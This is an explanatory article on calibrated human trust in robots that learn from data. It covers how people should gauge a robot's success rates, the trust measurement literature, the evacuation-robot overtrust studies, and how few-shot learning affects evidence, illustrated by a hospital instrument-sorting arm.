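# Calibrated trust in robots: data-efficient learning, transparency and explanation

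## Robots that learn, and the people who must decide when to rely on them

Calibrated trust in robots is trust that matches what a robot can actually do. It is a topic in human-robot interaction, a field between robotics and psychology. People who work beside a robot they did not build, such as a nurse, a warehouse worker or someone who has hired one to clean a kitchen, must decide many times a day whether to let it act, check its work or take over. People who trust the robot too much let errors through, while those who trust it too little do work it could have done and may never find out that it could. Psychologists were studying the same problem in process control decades ago. Robots that learn from data make it harder because their abilities change with training and nobody, including their makers, has a full list of them.

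### Robots in homes and hospitals

In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) argue that robots are entering human environments faster than anyone can establish when they deserve trust. They distinguish a person's trust from the robot's trustworthiness in a given setting, which they treat as how far its body, behaviour and signals support appropriate reliance.

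A cleaning service in San Francisco fits their description. Tau Robotics charges $30 an hour for a humanoid that vacuums, cleans counters and takes out the trash, in a pilot open to 1,000 households, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026). Technicians in virtual-reality goggles supervise remotely and step in when the robot gets stuck. Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, said of the robot's abilities that "we are not entirely sure ourselves where the limits are". Another company, 1X, plans to deliver its home robot, NEO, with basic autonomy and let owners book a remote expert for unfamiliar or complicated tasks, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). NEO's owners, rather than technicians, will have to work out in advance which tasks need an expert.

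Figure, another maker of humanoids, published success rates in September 2026 for a robot that tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes where the company had collected no data. The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Levi's *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»* (2026). Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) explains that Figure gave no partial credit and counted any safety intervention as a failure. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* (2026) points out that the results are the company's own and have not been independently peer reviewed. Even if the rate is accurate, it is much too low for a householder to leave the robot unsupervised, though high enough to take the robot seriously. Because the rate is an average over three chores and 30 homes, she also can't use it to predict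 how well the robot would do a particular chore in her own home.

Hospital robots so far mostly carry things. Moxi, a robot that delivers medication, linens and lab samples, was working in 25 US hospitals by early 2026, according to its maker's count in CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries* (2026). PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026) reports that a German company, NEURA Robotics, launched a robot in September that moves empty beds. Handling instruments is harder, and the example that follows is invented.

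In a hospital's sterile-services department, where staff clean and repack surgical instruments, a robot arm picks items off a table and sorts them into trays. The technician who taught the arm now supervises it. Roboticists would call her a domain expert, because she knows the instruments thoroughly but has no training in robotics. The arm puts steel tools in the right tray 95% of the time, but its success rate is 40% for clear plastic parts, whose edges barely show on camera.

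Suppose a batch holds 16 steel tools and 4 plastic parts. If she lets the arm sort everything, she should expect 3.2 errors (0.8 on steel, 2.4 on plastic). If she sorts the four plastic parts herself, without mistakes, she should expect only the 0.8 errors on steel. Checking all twenty items would catch nearly everything but save her little time. The arm's accuracy averages 84% over the batch, but it is 95% on steel and 40% on plastic, so she needs to know which items it sorts reliably and which it doesn't.

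### Policy, state, action, reward and Q-value

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a robot uses to choose an action from what it observes. The state $s$ is the situation at a given moment, here the item on the table and the position of the arm. The robot observes the state only through camera images and joint readings, which may leave out something important. An action $a$ is a movement or command. Roboticists write the policy as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The reward $r$ is a numerical score for what happens at each step.

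Since most tasks take several steps, what counts is the total. *LeRobot* (2026), which presents an open-source library for robot learning, gives the standard form:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

This is the expected sum of rewards over a task under the policy $\pi$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The action-value, or Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expected sum if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on.

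The sorting arm has three possible actions. It can place the item in a tray at once, turn the item under a lamp before placing it, or call the technician. The reward is +1 for a correct placement, −1 for a wrong tray or a drop, −0.05 for turning, and −0.1 for a call, which ends the episode. Turning a clear plastic part makes its edges catch the light and raises the chance of a correct placement from 40% to 70%, but turning a steel part changes nothing. For a plastic part, placing it at once has an expected return of $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$. Turning it first has an expected return of $-0.05 + 0.9 \times (0.7 - 0.3) = 0.31$, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$.

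| Item on the table | Q: place at once | Q: turn, then place | Q: call the technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel forceps | 0.90 | 0.76 | −0.10 |
| Clear plastic part | −0.20 | 0.31 | −0.10 |

The best policy is to place steel parts at once and turn plastic parts first. But the arm must estimate these values from experience, nearly all of it with steel. Suppose its estimate for placing a plastic part at once is also about 0.90. It then places the part at once and usually gets it wrong. To the technician, the movement looks the same as the one she has watched succeed on forceps all morning.

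### How people teach a robot

The most direct way to teach a robot a task is to demonstrate it. The technician steers the arm through the task while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements, and a network learns to predict the movements from the images. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning. It needs no reward function and, as *LeRobot* notes, it reduces the risks of exploration. Recent versions learn a distribution over actions because people do the same thing in several ways. If the technician sometimes takes forceps by the rings and sometimes by the shank, the average of the two grasps may close on nothing. A purely cloned policy contains no Q-values. The probability it assigns to an action estimates how likely the demonstrator was to take that action, so a high probability is not in itself a reason to trust that the action will work.

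A second approach is to infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Gombolay (2024), in *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability*, treats this as a decision problem with a missing reward function, which exists only in the teacher's mind. Inverse reinforcement learning reconstructs a reward function from demonstrations and looks for a policy that scores well on it. A reward function can carry over to a new table layout where copied movements would miss. However, many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. If scissors always went into the left tray, and the left tray was always the emptier one, the data support both "use the left tray" and "use the emptier tray". Teachers also differ. Gombolay cites a 1992 finding that pilots flew the same task so differently that a separate policy for each was more practical than pooling their data.

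In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function and the robot learns by trial and error. The robot could discover a technique that no demonstrator thought of, such as turning plastic under the lamp, but it will also drop instruments as it learns. Gombolay adds that in real applications, specialists have typically had to tune the reward extensively by hand. Developers often combine methods. Koch told CBS News that Tau's robots will first learn to imitate human performance and then to exceed it.

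Much current work starts from a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Developers take a model that has already learned to connect pictures with text from internet-scale data and train it further to output actions. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) explains why they build on such a model. Figure's *Helix* (2025) uses two networks, a slower one that interprets the scene and the goal and a faster one that converts that interpretation into movement 200 times a second. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained its π0.5 model (2025) on about 400 hours of robot data from real homes, along with data from other robots, laboratory tasks, supervisors' verbal instructions and captioned web images.

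A user then fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples of the task. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations each of picking, placing and pushing, and discarded every episode that failed a quality check. That data contained no collisions or displaced objects. Most of what shaped the policy came from data the technician has never seen, so her memory of what she taught it is a poor guide to what it will do, even though fine-tuning would feel to her like ordinary imitation learning.

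### Why a learned policy is harder to judge than a program

A conventional industrial robot follows a written program that people can check. If one person writes a rule that items longer than 18 cm go in tray B, another can read it, find the case it misses and correct it. The contrast with robots that learn is one of degree, because programs can be long and wrong, and a programmed robot may depend on a camera that misreads.

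A learned policy replaces the text with a very large set of numbers. Figure said in *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* (2025) that it extended its model from logistics work to folding towels by adding only a dataset, without changing the architecture or training settings. Nobody wrote a rule for where to grip a towel, and likewise no engineer could look up what the sorting arm does with clear plastic.

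Testers also cannot try every state. An image of just 100 black-or-white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, about $10^{30}$, and a real camera image is far bigger. Testers have to sample, and *Teach and Grow* (2026) states that reliability extends only to the physical conditions that someone has validated. The samples are often small. In *KnowDemo* (2026), researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on simulated demonstrations and ran 20 real trials per task, with success rates of 50% to 70%. If a policy succeeds in 12 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 39% to 78%.

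A rough average success rate may not be enough, because failures cluster in places that a newcomer would not guess. The steel-and-plastic example is invented, but real policies have similar splits. The KnowDemo policies failed when something hid the target object, or when a cabinet stood far from its position in the demonstrations. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) compared several policies trained on the same 500 demonstrations and found that they did well with bread and towels but worse with rigid blocks, which slip if the grasp is slightly wrong. Most people would probably have expected cloth to be harder.

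Standard tests can hide the problem. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) had to obstruct the camera view in half the episodes of a common simulated benchmark because two policies otherwise failed too rarely to provide enough failures to study. On a real arm, a policy fine-tuned on 510 demonstrations failed in 254 of 399 runs over eight tasks. The tasks and hardware differ, so the gap is not a precise measure, but anyone who had seen only the benchmark results would have expected far too much of the arm.

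A robot's capability can also change when it is updated. In *Failing Forward* (2026), π0.5 completed 11% to 16% of trials with unseen objects or clutter when trained only on successful examples, and 41% to 55% once the training data included corrected failures. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, still lists generalisation among the field's weak points. A judgement the technician formed in March may therefore overestimate or underestimate the robot after an update in April.

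### From design to reliance

Designers who want to help her work from a hypothesis that they seldom spell out. It is a chain:

design of the robot → better evidence for the person → more accurate trust → better reliance

Four kinds of design support the first link. If the arm learns from few examples, the technician can teach and correct it herself, and quickly see what her corrections changed. If its abstractions match hers, so that both treat "transparent" as a category, she can work out which items will give it trouble. Disclosure would show her the arm's confidence on a screen before it closes the gripper. With explanation, she would learn why the arm acts as it does, or how it would act on parts she has not yet tried.

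Any of these steps can fail. The evidence may not improve. For example, a display that shows 90% confidence for plastic is worse than a blank screen. Leaving people to rely on watching the robot is also risky. Gombolay cites an experiment in which people who troubleshot a black-box robot only by observing its attempts became worse at teaching it. He also reports that the same kind of explanation can help some users and harm others.

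Good evidence may then fail to change people's trust, because other things affect it too. Pagliarani and colleagues describe a study in which one brief encounter with a soft gripper significantly raised caregivers' trust in robots. Yet a soft gripper can still apply unsafe forces or be poorly controlled. The technician might likewise see the robot fail with the plastic parts, put it down to a bad morning, and keep the opinion she formed when it handled forceps.

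Lower trust does not always stop people from relying on a robot, so the last link, from trust to reliance, is less secure than it looks. In another experiment that Pagliarani and colleagues cite, people complied with irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot even though they rated it less reliable and less trustworthy. A technician with thirty trays waiting could also go along with the robot despite knowing about the plastic.

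Reliance can also improve without any change in trust. An engineer could program the arm to stop at every transparent item and wait for the technician, and errors would fall regardless of what the technician believed about the arm. Fewer sorting errors in a trial therefore do not show that anyone's trust became more accurate. To test the hypothesis, researchers have to measure what the person believes about the robot and how the person uses it, and compare both with how often the robot succeeds.

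## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Comparing a person's trust with a robot's abilities requires a definition of trust. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that much of the field still follows, Lee and See define it as the attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. In *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, Wagner uses a trust fall to explain why the definition includes vulnerability. Someone who stays upright scores 6 points whatever the partner does. Someone who leans back scores 12 if the partner catches them and nothing if not. Only the person who leans back is vulnerable to what the partner does, and leaning back gives a higher expected score only if a catch is more likely than not.

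Lee and See drew on work dating back to the 1980s. Muir had studied operators who could control a simulated plant by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, summarize the results as showing that people rated their trust higher when the automation was more reliable, and then used it more. Lee and Moray added that operators were more likely to rely on a machine when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the name misuse to relying on automation for a job it can't do well, and disuse to rejecting automation that is capable of the job. Lee and See's example of misuse is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. Their example of disuse is paper-mill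 operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, which distinguishes it from behaviours such as misuse and disuse. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See object that these definitions confuse the effect of trust with the effects of workload, self-confidence and anything else that changes behaviour. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

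A robot's success rate is only the most easily measured part of its trustworthiness. Lee and See sort the evidence for trust into performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). In the workshop paper *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, Sanneman and Shah (2020) imagine a factory robot that gives its human teammate all three kinds of information. The teammate learns that the robot places 90% of items correctly, moves only the objects in its programmed schedule, and can lift parts of up to 10 kg but cannot sense whether a person is in its workspace. That last limitation matters a great deal to the teammate, who could watch the robot place a thousand parts without discovering it.

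### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as how closely trust matches capability. They call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust, though the more common term is now undertrust.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose a hospital has two sorting arms, one that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 95%, and a technician expects 75% from the first and 80% from the second. She has ranked them correctly, but their success rates differ by 35 points and her expectations differ by only 5. Poor resolution of this kind leads people to overtrust the weaker machine and undertrust the better one.

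Specificity can be functional or temporal. Functional specificity is high when a person has separate levels of trust for a machine's separate functions and modes, rather than one level for the whole machine. Temporal specificity is high when she adjusts her trust as conditions change from one moment to the next, rather than only in response to long-term changes.

Writing trust as an expected success rate makes these ideas easier to use. Let $c_k$ be the robot's capability under condition $k$, let $t_k$ be the success rate the person expects, and let $w_k$ be the share of the work done under that condition. The calibration error is $t_k - c_k$, which is positive for overtrust and negative for undertrust. Averaging this error across conditions can hide miscalibration because errors of opposite sign cancel.

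Take the arm that sorts surgical instruments, and suppose it has now learned to turn clear plastic parts under the lamp before placing them. It succeeds with 96% of metal items, which make up 80% of the work, and with 70% of plastic items, which make up the other 20%. Its overall success rate is $0.8 \times 0.96 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 90.8\%$. If the technician expects 90.8% from every item, her average error is

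$$0.8\,(0.908 - 0.96) + 0.2\,(0.908 - 0.70) = 0$$

Her trust is perfectly calibrated by that measure, even though she undertrusts the arm by about 5 points on metal and overtrusts it by about 21 points on plastic.

### What a wrong belief costs

Whether those errors matter depends on what she does with her beliefs. Suppose checking an item takes her 1 minute and catches every error, and an error she misses takes 10 minutes to fix, because someone has to reopen the tray and find the right instrument.

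| What she checks | Minutes spent checking, per item | Minutes lost to missed errors, per item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Everything | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Plastic only | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

Her best choice is to check only the plastic. But if she thinks the arm is 90.8% reliable on every item, she has no reason to treat plastic differently, and checking nothing looks better than checking everything. Although her estimate is correct on average, she loses 0.40 minutes per item compared with checking only the plastic, or 80 minutes over 200 items.

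A check is worth making when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm from missing it, exceeds the effort of checking. Here that means checking any item for which the arm's success rate is below 90%. The rate is above 90% for metal and well below it for plastic. The overall average is just above 90%, so it doesn't show that plastic needs checking.

Some calibration errors are therefore harmless. A technician who expected a success rate of 99% on metal and 50% on plastic would be wrong about both, but she would still check the right items. Functional specificity helps her more than getting each estimate right to within a few percentage points. Temporal specificity can matter just as much. If a smear on the camera lens lowers the arm's success rate on metal to 85%, leaving metal unchecked loses an average of 1.5 minutes per item, so she should check it until someone wipes the lens.

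### Measuring what the robot can do

The example gives the technician the arm's true success rates. In practice nobody has them, and people have to estimate them from trials. Suppose the arm sorts 18 of 20 items correctly. The obvious estimate is 90%, but a somewhat better or worse arm could easily have produced the same result. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method finds the range of success rates that fit. Its lower end $p_L$ is the rate at which 18 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

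$$\sum_{k=18}^{20} \binom{20}{k} p_L^{\,k} (1-p_L)^{20-k} = 0.025$$

The upper end is the rate at which 18 or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. (Wilson's approximate method gives a slightly narrower one, about 70% to 97%.) An arm that succeeds 68% of the time needs constant checking, while one that succeeds 99% of the time needs almost none, so 20 trials are too few to answer the technician's question. Even 20 successes out of 20 would give an interval that starts at 83%, below her threshold of 90%.

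How many trials she needs depends on how far the true rate is from the threshold. It takes far fewer trials to find out that a robot is poor at something than to establish that it is good enough to leave alone. If the arm gets 14 of 20 plastic parts right, the interval runs from about 46% to 88%, and she already knows to check plastic. Metal takes more trials because 96% is close to the 90% threshold. With 96 successes in 100 trials, the interval runs from just over 90% to about 99%, which barely clears the threshold.

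Pooling the metal and plastic trials makes the problem worse because it hides how the arm does on each material. A batch of 20 items in the usual proportions has 16 metal items and 4 plastic ones. If the arm's two failures were both on plastic, it succeeded on 2 of the 4 plastic items, and the interval for its success rate on plastic runs from about 7% to 93%. To narrow that interval, a tester has to test plastic items far more often than they turn up in ordinary work.

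These intervals also assume that the trials are independent and that the arm later works under the same conditions. Retraining the arm or switching tray suppliers breaks the second assumption. A count of successes also treats all failures alike. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that evaluations should report rare but serious events separately, since a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials. Small tests are especially poor at ruling out such events. If an arm never lunges in 20 trials, the 95% interval for its rate of lunging still extends up to about 17%.

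Researchers who study trust mostly avoid this problem by choosing the system's capability themselves. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 publications and found that most varied the system's abilities, usually its reliability. In one experiment, participants worked with a system that was correct 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In another, reliability fell from 100% to 67%, then to 50%, then to zero. This gives the experimenters a true value to compare trust with. But many participants therefore worked with a machine whose error rate someone had set, whereas a learned policy's errors cluster in situations that nobody chose in advance.

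### Measuring what people think of it

Researchers usually measure trust by asking participants about it. Sixteen of the studies in the survey used Jian and colleagues' scale of trust in automation, and others used a single question of their own. Several scales have separate items on performance, process and purpose, but Wischnewski and colleagues found that few researchers analysed them separately. The two studies they cite that did so found different effects on each.

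A questionnaire about a person's general tendency to trust machines can mislead. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. A general tendency to trust machines is evidently not the same as overtrust in a particular one.

Agreement scales don't measure trust in the same units as capability. If the technician rates her trust at 5 out of 7, there is no way to tell whether that is too high for an arm that succeeds 70% of the time. A researcher can instead ask her to predict how many of the next 20 plastic parts the arm will put in the right tray. Her answer can be compared directly with the robot's record, and the researcher can repeat the question for metal parts or for a day when the lamp is broken. However, a prediction captures only her belief about performance, which is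 narrower than trust as Lee and See define it.

Researchers can also record behavior, such as whether someone accepts a recommendation, how long she takes to respond, or how often she takes over from the robot. Some regard these measures as more objective than self-reports, although they directly measure reliance rather than trust. A person may take over because she enjoys the work, or let the robot continue because she is busy.

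After measuring trust, researchers still have to compare it with capability. Wischnewski and colleagues found that most researchers tested whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. This test is purely relative, so a technician who expected 95% on metal and 90% on plastic would pass even while overestimating the arm on plastic by 20 points. Some researchers calculate how strongly trust changes as reliability changes. This comes closer to what Lee and See meant by resolution, but a person whose trust changes a lot may be overreacting.

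A more demanding approach is to work out the best possible behaviour and measure how far people depart from it. In one experiment, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles, knowing that both speed and accuracy would count. They could inspect each image themselves or delegate it to an automated aid. The researchers used the aid's reliability to calculate how many images a participant ought to delegate, so that delegating 18 counted as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust. This approach follows the same logic as the sorting example and has the same drawback, because the behaviour doesn't reveal its cause. A technician who checks nothing may think the arm is 90.8% reliable on everything, or she may know that it is less reliable on plastic but want to finish work sooner.

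Sanneman recommends using a trust scale together with a behavioural measure. That seems right, and a prediction of success rates would be a useful third measure. But better measures would not make up for the limited settings in which researchers have used them. Wischnewski and colleagues counted 61 laboratory studies, 40 online studies and no field studies. Few studies recruited experts, and only two papers concerned medicine. The survey excluded many medical papers because their researchers tried to raise trust without checking whether the system deserved it.

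### When people follow a robot they have seen fail

The case for measuring attitude and behaviour separately rests largely on experiments in which people went along with robots they had seen perform badly. One example is *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room. It took an efficient route for some volunteers, but for others it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The volunteers then filled in a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door, and the experimenters filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

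When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in by was the other way, marked with exit signs. All 26 volunteers followed the robot, including 13 who had seen it guide well and 13 who had seen it guide badly. Robinette had expected the second group to ignore it.

The team then tried harder to discourage people from following the robot. In some sessions the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. In others it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. Only three of the 42 people in the study used the marked exit, Robinette told R&D World.

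The finding that people followed the robot is solid for that building on those days, but the conclusion that they overtrusted it is less secure. Nobody measured how often the robot would lead people to safety, so their trust can't be compared with its capability. In the main conditions the back exit was real, so following the robot to it was not obviously a mistake. Following it towards the dark room was clearly a mistake, but Wagner, a co-author, says six people were in that condition. The main groups were also small. When 13 out of 13 people follow the robot, the 95% interval for the proportion who would follow it starts at about 75%, so the robot's earlier mistakes might have deterred up to a quarter of people without the experiment revealing it.

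The volunteers' reasons for following the robot are also unclear. Wagner reports that they said they trusted it, but that few noticed the exit sign and that they gave the emergency low scores for realism. Some may have followed the robot because it was the only thing they were looking at, or because they assumed a university experiment would not put them in danger. The researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. In their earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2019) acknowledge that some of their experiments conflict with their framework, which ties trust to risk.

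A later experiment also found a high rate of following. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) exposed 112 unsuspecting people, alone or in groups, to a smoke alarm and had a robot offer to lead them to a distant and less familiar exit. About 95% followed it. This confirms that people will follow a robot when an alarm sounds, but it doesn't show how much they discount a robot's earlier errors.

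In the evacuation study, people said they trusted the robot and acted accordingly. The experiment with the faulty home robot gives clearer evidence that attitude and behaviour can differ. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) compared people who met the faulty robot with people who met the same robot working correctly. Those who met the faulty robot rated it less trustworthy but still followed its requests, and the two groups hardly differed in their decisions about whether to comply. Those decisions did depend on the request itself, including whether its effects could be undone. A researcher with only the ratings would have concluded that participants had adjusted sensibly to the faults, while one with only the compliance data would have concluded that they hadn't noticed them.

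Wagner describes a similar gap in an experiment by Booth and colleagues, in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. In interviews afterwards, 15 students said they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. It would be odd to call that trust. Politeness, curiosity and the wish to be a cooperative participant can all produce compliance, and displaying the robot's success rate would not change any of them.

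### How trust carries over to a new task

People rarely have a record of how a robot performs on the exact task in front of them, so they extrapolate from tasks they have seen. Xie and colleagues studied this in an online game with 400 players. Players either let a drone choose where to fly or gave up points to control it themselves. In the first task, the drone searched for targets in different weather, and players saw the results. The more capable drone succeeded 100% of the time in clear weather, 83% in rain and 66% in thunderstorms, while the less capable one succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or thunderstorms. The drones also differed in how much risk they took to reach more targets.

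The players then had to judge the same drone at two new tasks without seeing any results. Mapping required the same ability to take photographs in bad weather but involved no choice between a safer and a riskier site. Fire-fighting involved that choice but required a different ability. Among the 200 players who knew their partner was a robot, estimates of the drone's capability differed from those in the search task by 0.14 for mapping and 0.17 for fire-fighting, on a scale from 0 to 1. Estimates of its willingness to take risks differed by 0.22 for mapping and 0.16 for fire-fighting. So players carried over their view of its capability more when the new task required the same ability, and their view of its willingness to take risks more when the task involved a similar choice. The difference between tasks for capability is small but statistically significant.

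The players' decisions also depended on more than overall trust. A statistical model that used only stated trust predicted their choices clearly worse than one that added capability, intention and the player's own preferences. Players who liked risk were more willing to delegate to a drone they thought liked risk, while cautious players were less willing to do so. Players who believed another person was controlling the drone reported more trust, but they did not delegate to it significantly more often in statistical terms.

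The drone never actually mapped anything or fought a fire, so the experiment cannot show whether the players' extrapolations were accurate, which is the important question for a learned policy. The technician who has watched the arm handle forceps will expect it to handle scissors, and she will probably be right. She might expect the same of a clear plastic clamp of about the same size and shape, and be wrong because the arm has trouble detecting edges. She extrapolates based on what makes items similar to her, which may not be what makes them similar for the robot.

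There is little evidence on how a robot's failure in one task affects people's trust in it for another. *Effects of Task-Dependent Robot Errors on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) reports tentative support for the idea that people keep more trust in a robot if its earlier failure was in an unrelated task, but the pilot had only nine participants. Whether they should keep that trust depends on the cause of the failure, since a robot that drops a cup because its gripper is worn will probably drop a medicine bottle too.

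Sanneman argues that people need global information about a robot as well as trust in its particular functions, because they cannot avoid extrapolating. Her example is a semi-autonomous car with plenty of training data from highways and little from cities. Its driver should trust it differently in the two places, but she will never experience every kind of road in advance, so an overall figure such as miles between failures gives her a starting point. The 90.8% average is useful in the same way. It is a reasonable first guess about an item unlike any the technician has seen, but a poor guide to plastic once she knows how the robot performs on it.

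### The objection that trust is a relationship

Lee himself, writing later with Erin Chiou, objected to treating trust as a level that should match another level, as this section has done so far. They argue that trust is a relationship that develops as people and machines respond to one another, and that the matching view leaves out most of what matters. Lee and See were already leaning toward this position in their 2004 review, where they wrote that trust "describes a relationship" that depends on both parties and on the goals at stake.

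The sorting example supports the objection. If a missed error costs 30 minutes instead of 10, the threshold for checking rises from 90% to about 97%, and the technician should now check metal as well, even though neither the arm nor her beliefs have changed. If a manager has tuned the arm for speed and the technician cares about accuracy, she has another reason for caution that a success rate doesn't capture. The drone players' attention to intentions suggests that people do reason this way.

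Her reliance can also change how well the arm performs, which is a more awkward problem for the calibration view. If she sorts every plastic part herself, the arm gets no experience with plastic and stays at 70%, but if she lets it try and corrects it, its success rate may rise. The success rate her trust is supposed to match therefore depends partly on how much she has trusted the arm.

The technician still needs to know whether the arm will put the next plastic part in the right tray. That question has an answer at a given moment, and she needs some estimate of it to decide whether to check. A good working relationship can't replace that estimate, because she can get on well with a robot whose mistakes she isn't catching. The objection does defeat the idea of a single, permanent trust score for each robot. But Lee and See's definition doesn't require such a score, since it refers to a person's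 goals and is specific to a function and a moment.

Part of the objection still holds in practice. The technician can use a calibrated estimate to decide how to treat the arm as it is today, but following it too strictly could keep the arm from improving. Checking each plastic part after the arm has placed it takes her a minute, but each check adds a trial to her estimate and gives the arm a correction to learn from when it has made a mistake.

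## Learning from few examples, and knowing when they are enough

The technician corrected four plastic parts this morning, which will help the arm only if it can learn from a handful of corrections rather than thousands. Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is how few demonstrations, corrections or trials a robot needs to reach a given performance. The claim "It learned from 20 demonstrations" is of little use to a hospital without the success rate the robot then reached and the test conditions.

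### Why few examples might help calibration

Engineers want data efficiency mostly because robot data is expensive to collect, but it may also help people calibrate their trust. If a robot needs few examples, a domain expert with little time to spare can teach, test and correct it herself instead of leaving all of that to engineers. She should then know more about what the robot can do than someone who received it ready-made.

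Experts' time is a constraint. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), collecting 200 human rankings of a robot arm's attempts at one task took about a day. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) points out that reinforcement learning becomes too slow to be practical if a person has to score the robot's behaviour in every round.

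It is less clear that the expert will end up with good evidence. Data efficiency reduces the number of demonstrations she has to give but not the number of tests she has to run, which depends on the standard the arm has to meet and not on how it learned. For the 95% interval on its success rate to start at 90% or above, she needs to see at least 36 successes in a row. If the arm learned from five demonstrations, that is about seven tests per demonstration, and she needs a separate run for each kind of item. If she stops after five successes out of five, the interval starts at 48%, though most people would be impressed by that result. A robot that learns quickly can therefore raise her trust faster than the evidence justifies.

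Fewer examples also leave more conditions untried. If one item in twenty is clear plastic, ten demonstrations on randomly chosen items have a 60% chance of including no clear plastic, compared with 0.6% for a hundred demonstrations. An expert can do better than random choice by picking unusual items, but only if she realises which items are unusual for the robot.

Habibian and colleagues also point out that people find out what a robot has learned partly by watching it learn, so a method that needs less teaching gives the teacher fewer chances to see what the robot has grasped and what still confuses it. The argument for data efficiency therefore works best if she spends the saved time on testing. If she has two hours, spending twenty minutes on teaching and the rest on varied tests would tell her far more about what the robot has learned than two hours of demonstrations.

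### Getting more out of each example

A robot can need fewer real trials if it learns a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and the robot's action. The robot fits the model to the trials it has made, then practises inside the model, where dropping forceps does no harm. But prediction errors build up over long sequences. If each predicted step is right 98% of the time, a 50-step prediction is right throughout only about 36% of the time. A model fitted almost entirely to steel may also predict that plastic will behave like steel, and a policy trained in it will learn to handle plastic that way. The technician doesn't see this practice, so it adds nothing to her own evidence.

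Preference queries economise on the person's effort instead. The robot shows two ways of doing a task and asks which she prefers. People find this easier than giving consistent scores, according to Habibian and colleagues. A common model of the answers is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

where $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the total rewards the person would assign to the two movements. The bigger the difference, the more predictable her choice. A two-way answer carries at most one bit of information, so picking out one of 1,000 candidate reward functions takes at least ten answers, even if she never makes a mistake and every question splits the remaining candidates in half.

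A robot that asks badly chosen questions needs to ask many more of them. In the earlier example, the scissors always went into the left tray, which was always the emptier one. If the arm shows two movements that differ only in speed, the answer won't reveal which rule the technician follows. If it shows scissors going into a nearly full left tray and then into an empty right tray, one answer is almost enough to identify the rule. In active learning, the robot chooses questions based on what it expects to learn from them. Habibian and colleagues report that robots using such methods infer people's preferences more accurately and efficiently than robots that offer randomly chosen options.

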